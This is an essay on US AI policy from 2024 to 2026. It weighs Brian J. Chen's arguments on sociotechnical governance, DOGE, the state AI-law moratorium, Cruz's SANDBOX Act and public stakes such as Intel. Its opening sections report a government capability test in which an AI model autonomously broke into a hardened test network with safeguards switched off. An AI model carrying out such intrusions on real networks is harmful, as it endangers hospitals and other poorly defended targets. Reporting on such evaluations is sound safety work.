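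OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network and worked with a security firm. The model's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. It formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built its own tools. The institute tested it from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it later that month.

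These results count against two of Chen's claims. He wrote that ordinary technologies can produce the same harm as advanced ones, but OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. He and Metcalf also wrote that the foremost question is not how advanced a technology's capabilities are. For a model that can break into a well-protected network for less than $200, few questions seem more urgent. The results make the senators' interest in capabilities look sensible, though computation and parameter counts are only rough guides to capabilities that can be tested directly.

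Such tests can also change what a company does. OpenAI wrote that early evaluations of a still unreleased Astra model could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily.

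Chen's side can fairly reply that the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model this way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had already acknowledged that its simulations lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. The damage the model does therefore depends on who can get around its safeguards and who is guarding the network. The signatories of the Raimondo letter had made this point about cyberattacks, writing that human behavior and institutional norms can matter at least as much as technical vulnerabilities.

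Context can also make the danger worse. Zero Energy followed many good security practices, and plenty of small hospitals and town governments do not. An official who asked about surrounding systems and power would find those places, which have nobody on duty at night and no money to hire anyone. But the official would have no reason to ask about this model without the capability test.

Governments need both social and technical expertise. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Chen's colleagues Oduro and Kneese urged the federal government to hire social scientists and humanities scholars without requiring them to have technical training. At about the same time, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) warned in *Position* that governments lacked the technical tools to carry out their own plans for AI. The sepsis tool illustrates the shortage of social expertise, and a five-month effort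 to build one test suggests that the technical shortage is just as real.

### Prompts or decisions

The three questions are more useful for finding problems than for deciding how to fix them. Officials who gave the same answers about the home-care app could still disagree about whether to abolish it, limit its data or add an appeal. Chen and Metcalf acknowledge this, calling the questions starting points rather than a full policy toolkit.

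Some of their recommendations would determine when agencies can use AI. Requiring agencies to discontinue AI that has not been shown to work in practice would move the burden of proof from the people it harms to the people who want to use it, though someone would still have to decide how much proof is enough. The proposed ban on AI in benefits decisions would apply however well the software works, so it requires neither that judgment nor a sociotechnical study.

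Capability tests have the same limitation. The Zero Energy result did not determine whether OpenAI should release GPT-6.2 Astra. The company rated the model "Critical" and released it with safeguards. A government that wanted a different outcome would have needed a rule requiring it.

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) uses two case studies to argue that meaningful relationships embed sociotechnical research in AI governance, and that "translating" findings into policy is not enough. Three of the four authors work at Data & Society, so this is partly a judgment on their own institute's methods. The argument also implies that influence is easily lost when officials leave. Chen's coalition sent its letter to Raimondo and copied five other senior officials, and a year later none of the six was still in the same job.

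## The Trump administration's AI policy, 2025–2026

The officials Chen had petitioned left office when the Biden administration ended. From early 2025 he wrote mostly against their successors, first about AI in government, then about state laws, and then about the money and power the federal government was putting behind the AI industry.

### AI inside government

In *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*, Chen (2025) challenges the "AI-first" strategy of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office led by Elon Musk. He rejects four claims: that AI can do many federal workers' jobs, that it decides objectively whom to fire and what to cut, that it can find waste and fraud, and that efficiency should be the government's top priority. On fraud, he cites Indiana, which signed a $1 billion contract to automate its welfare offices and canceled it after more than a million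 people had lost or been refused benefits, a 54 percent increase over three years. That number includes everyone turned away, some of whom may have been ineligible.

In June 2025 Chen and Data & Society's research director, Alice Marwick, sent the House oversight committee a written statement, *Statement for the Record* (Marwick and Chen, 2025). They accuse DOGE of breaking privacy law by opening and combining records that agencies must keep apart, such as tax returns and Social Security files. They also repeat the Indiana figure, but now say the million people "wrongly" lost their benefits or were denied them. Marwick and Chen call the Trump administration's replacement for Biden's OMB memo "well-aligned" with careful purchasing, but object that agencies were rushing to adopt AI without such checks. At one agency, use of a new chatbot jumped from 1,500 employees to 13,000 in one day.

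A year later Chen addressed New York City's Commission on Government Efficiency, which has no connection to DOGE. In *Statement for the Record Regarding Modernizing Government and Streamlining Government Technology*, Chen (2026) advises the city to consult residents and staff before buying any AI, test products before using them, and prefer small models built for one task over expensive general ones.

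His evidence about the technology was getting old by then. He grants that AI's advances are impressive but writes that it "remains error-laden, biased, inaccurate, and dysfunctional". His footnote cites a paper from June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. The same paper supports nearly the same sentence in both 2025 documents. A city official can't learn much from that paper about a model on sale in 2026. The purchasing advice doesn't depend on the paper, since a city should test a good product too.

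### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a moratorium on state AI regulation (Bullock 2025). It would have barred states for ten years, with some exceptions, from enforcing laws that limit or regulate AI models or automated decision systems. Such a ban is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under the Senate's version, states that kept enforcing their AI laws could have lost their share of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure and rural internet, according to the Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute that opposed the plan.

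Chen and Oduro (2025) argue in *There's No Reason to Ban State AI Regulation*, published on June 18, that a ban on state AI regulation would hold back innovation, weaken protections for workers and consumers, and harm democracy by concentrating the tech industry's market power. They write that states would have to give up measures such as laws against discriminatory software in public programs, limits on landlords who set rents by algorithm, and rules on nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images.

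The moratorium's supporters made nearly the opposite argument about innovation. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* argues that a "patchwork" of state rules could crush startups before they become established. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* adds that almost all business involving AI is interstate commerce because data crosses state borders.

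They are right that compliance costs weigh more on small firms. If five states each required a different yearly audit of hiring software, at $40,000 an audit, Microsoft could easily pay the $200,000 bill, but it could bankrupt a company with ten employees. A single national rule would solve this problem, but the moratorium did not include one. The Center for Data Innovation's *Critics Were Wrong About the AI Moratorium* (2025) defends the gap as time for Congress to study the technology and concentrate on real harms. Ten years is a long time in this field, and companies already free of state rules would have little reason to help Congress write federal ones. But Chen and Oduro's own claim is hard to defend in general. A state testing rule might give hospitals the confidence to buy a new tool, while a badly written one might only add paperwork.

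Supporters reply that legal protections already cover AI. The Reason Foundation says existing rules on discrimination, child safety and housing apply to AI like anything else. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that general legal principles are enough and that heavier penalties for using AI will deter people from adopting it.

This answer works well for some of Chen and Oduro's examples and poorly for others. A landlord who refuses Black tenants breaks the law whether or not software made the choice. Rent-setting is harder, because landlords who follow the same program's advice may raise rents together without agreeing to, and competition law mostly applies to agreements. The answer also assumes that existing law will stay the same. Trump had already rejected disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. If the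 federal government abandons that theory, it will remain mainly in state law.

The Center for Data Innovation raises a more awkward objection for Chen, that a state-by-state approach makes it harder for underrepresented groups to influence policy because they must divide their time and money among many capitals. A trade association can afford fifty lobbyists more easily than a tenants' union can. But a tenants' union that fails in Congress can still win a law in Colorado, and the moratorium would have blocked that law's enforcement.

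Concerns about market power can also support arguments for or against AI rules. Lyons, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, expects AI-specific liability to favor wealthy companies over startups and nonprofits. Chen and Oduro expect the absence of state rules to do the same. Either can be true, depending on the law. An audit that every developer must pay for helps the largest ones, while a limit on rent-setting software mostly affects the companies that sell it and the landlords who use it.

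Views on the moratorium crossed party lines. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center (2025), and the National Small Business Association supported it. Fung (2025), in *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, hoped the moratorium would survive, although his center-left Progressive Policy Institute disliked the budget bill that contained it.

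### From the budget bill to the next Congress

The Senate struck the moratorium on July 1, 2025. The vote was 99 to 1, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) interprets the decision as a clear rejection. Chen and Oduro had correctly predicted that the idea would remain central in Congress even if it failed in the budget.

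Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that by mid-November House Republican leaders were considering attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, and that Trump backed them the next day. That attempt failed as well. In December Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and in March 2026 the administration was still asking Congress to override state AI laws.

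In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national regulatory framework. In a commentary on the draft, the Washington Legal Foundation concludes that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise (WLF, 2026). Unlike the proposal Chen and Oduro attacked, the draft would replace state rules with federal ones, so whether their worry about weaker protections applied would depend on how strong the federal rules were.

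After the November elections, attention turned to the Congress that meets in January 2027. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, says that its members want regulation he considers heavy-handed, but that the president, who prefers light-touch regulation, can veto any bill. Trump needs Congress to pass a statute overriding state laws, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to impose rules he rejects. While each side can block the other, the states keep their powers, which is most of what Chen and Oduro asked for.

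### Cruz's sandbox

Senator Ted Cruz, who also wanted a moratorium, introduced a separate bill, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply to the White House science office, OSTP, for waivers from federal regulations while they test a product or offer it temporarily (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*).

A lender, for example, might want an exemption from a rule that makes it give rejected borrowers specific reasons, because its model can't produce them. The responsible agency would have 90 days to answer, and if it didn't, the lender would get the waiver automatically. An agency that had just lost much of its staff could easily miss that deadline. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the bill, says a waiver would last up to two years, with extensions possible for up to ten, and that OSTP's director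 could overrule an agency that refused one.

Chen and Haven attacked the bill in The Hill two weeks later. Their op-ed, summarized on Data & Society's *Brian J. Chen* page, calls the bill a "liability shield" and a "free pass" for the industry. Cruz had already said that a sandbox was not a free pass. The law firm Steptoe supports him on one point. Its *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* describes the waivers as a government promise not to enforce a rule, which would still let consumers sue over harm. "Liability shield" is therefore too strong, although a rejected borrower who never learns the reason will have trouble proving anything in court.

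The SANDBOX Act does not ban state regulation, so a company with a federal waiver would still have to obey state law. Combined with a moratorium on state AI laws, the bill could have left that company with no federal or state rules specific to AI. It had not become law by February 2026, when AGORA, a database of AI legislation, last collected its text (*S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025).

### The Big AI State

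In *The Big AI State*, published in January 2026, Chen argues that the Trump administration is practicing industrial policy, or government action to shape which industries grow and how, on behalf of the largest tech companies. Waivers and moratoriums fit the common view that Trump is deregulating AI, but Chen argues that this view misses most of what is happening.

Chen traces the motive to the economy's dependence on AI spending. A president who takes credit for an AI boom has good reason to keep it going. Five tech companies put about $342 billion into AI and data centers in 2025. By one estimate he cites, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of that year without investment in data centers and information-processing technology.

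The government's first tool is *derisking*, which means using public money, guarantees or rule changes to make private investment safer. Governments usually do this where private money is scarce, as with clean energy. Data centers have plenty of investors, so Chen argues that the aim here is to make investors' returns more certain. Trump told agencies to exempt more data centers from environmental review and to lease them federal land. The Energy Department picked four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants, tax incentives and *offtake agreements*, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project will produce. An exemption from tariffs on computer equipment was worth an estimated $19 billion in 2025 alone.

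Some of the administration's AI policy is deregulation. Skipping an environmental review, for example, removes a rule and a chance for neighbors to object. Chen is right that the administration removes rules and spends public money for the same purpose, but he overstates the point when he writes that deregulation is "not" the problem.

The second tool is export finance. Under a July 2025 order, American companies propose "full-stack" packages for foreign countries, ranging from chips and data centers to models and applications. The Commerce Department selects some of these packages, which can get federal loans, guarantees, political risk insurance or equity investment. Dean Ball, the administration's AI Action Plan's main author, said the program's primary point was to help build data centers abroad.

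Chen worries that a buyer such as a health ministry can't easily replace one part of the package later, and that Washington could threaten to cut off the rest during a trade dispute. He acknowledges that most countries couldn't build a rival system alone, so for many of them the realistic alternative may be dependence on China. He asks how countries in the Global South could use their minerals and labor to bargain for better terms from both powers, but leaves the answer to others.

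### The Intel deal

The third tool is ownership. On August 22, 2025, the government announced that it would buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for about $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It used money from the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress had designed to provide grants and loans for domestic chip production. Intel agreed to keep supplying the Defense Department, and the government took no seats on the board.

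By Chen's standards, the government's stake in Intel was better than a grant. He complains that aid for data centers puts the risks on the public without giving it any of the rewards. The public shares in the rewards at Intel, since a $10 rise in the share price adds about $4.3 billion to the value of the government's stake. He notes that the deal is closer in spirit to a failed amendment by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren than to the CHIPS Act itself.

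He calls it a missed opportunity because the government got so little say. He proposes public ownership instead, as part of a "democratic industrial policy". His conditions include board seats, veto power, guaranteed representation for workers, limits on stock buybacks, a promise not to oppose unions, and binding commitments on labor and climate. The administration, by contrast, rejected "extraneous policy requirements" on publicly funded projects in its AI Action Plan, a phrase that could cover earlier CHIPS conditions such as child care for workers.

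There is a little evidence that the government can attach conditions when it invests in companies. When the Pentagon bought 15 percent of MP Materials, a rare earths producer, the company had to give up stock buybacks. But the Pentagon also gave it a price floor, a $150 million loan and a ten-year promise to buy the output of a new magnet factory at double the market rate, and most companies would accept some conditions in exchange for that much support.

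Chen mentions that critics in both parties called the stakes "socialist", but he doesn't respond to them. The label alone is a weak argument, but there is a good one behind it. A chipmaker has to make enormous, risky investments, abandon the ones that fail and sometimes close a factory. Each new veto lets someone block these decisions, and if Intel falls behind as a result, its workers lose too. A government that owns part of a chipmaker while also writing the rules and buying chips will be tempted to protect its own company from a better competitor.

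Chen could answer that private investors routinely attach conditions to their money, and that these markets are hardly free if the government is already paying billions to support them. Taxpayers who carry the risk can reasonably ask for something in return. That answer supports conditions on money the government is going to spend anyway, but it doesn't show that the government should buy more companies or would choose them well. Chen also asks, as a question for further study, what it would look like to turn whole sectors into public utilities. Doing so would need a much stronger case.

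### Who holds the shares

Chen warns that the government's stakes in companies may foster "private networks of patronage" and that a president could pressure a company just by threatening to sell. The threat would be serious at Intel, where selling the government's 433 million shares at once would probably drive down the share price.

Chen's alternative could make this worse, because a president with board seats and a veto has more ways to reward friends and punish critics than one with only shares. Chen wants to redirect state power rather than retreat from it, but each new president would inherit these powers. He calls for transparency rules and structured oversight, and asks what forms of democratic governance could protect publicly owned firms from partisan influence. In a footnote he points to a proposal for a National Investment Authority, a separate public institution that would manage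 long-term investment. An independent body might help if its directors served long, staggered terms and published their votes. Chen doesn't settle on any such safeguard, and without one there is little reason to give the government the powers he lists.

### If the models can reason

In the same brief, Chen writes that language models "often fail at basic reasoning tasks", citing a blog post from June 2025. Models still make mistakes, but this description is out of date after events in 2026 such as GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins at Zero Energy, the British test network.

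Chen fears that AI companies won't earn enough to justify their spending, which would leave the public with part of the loss. This concern partly depends on an older view of what AI can do. More capable models make high revenues more likely, though competition could still push prices down or companies could build too many data centers.

The argument about ownership doesn't depend on AI models being weak. If AI becomes enormously profitable, a government that took on risk without a share of the rewards will have made an even worse deal, and who sits on the boards will matter more.

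Chen's conditions, such as worker representation and limits on buybacks, also would not stop a stronger model from breaking into a hospital's network. He leaves open how the government could use ownership at "strategic chokepoints" of the supply chain to change the behavior of companies further down. He has labor and the public interest in mind, but the same influence over a chipmaker could let a government require the chipmaker's customers to test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.
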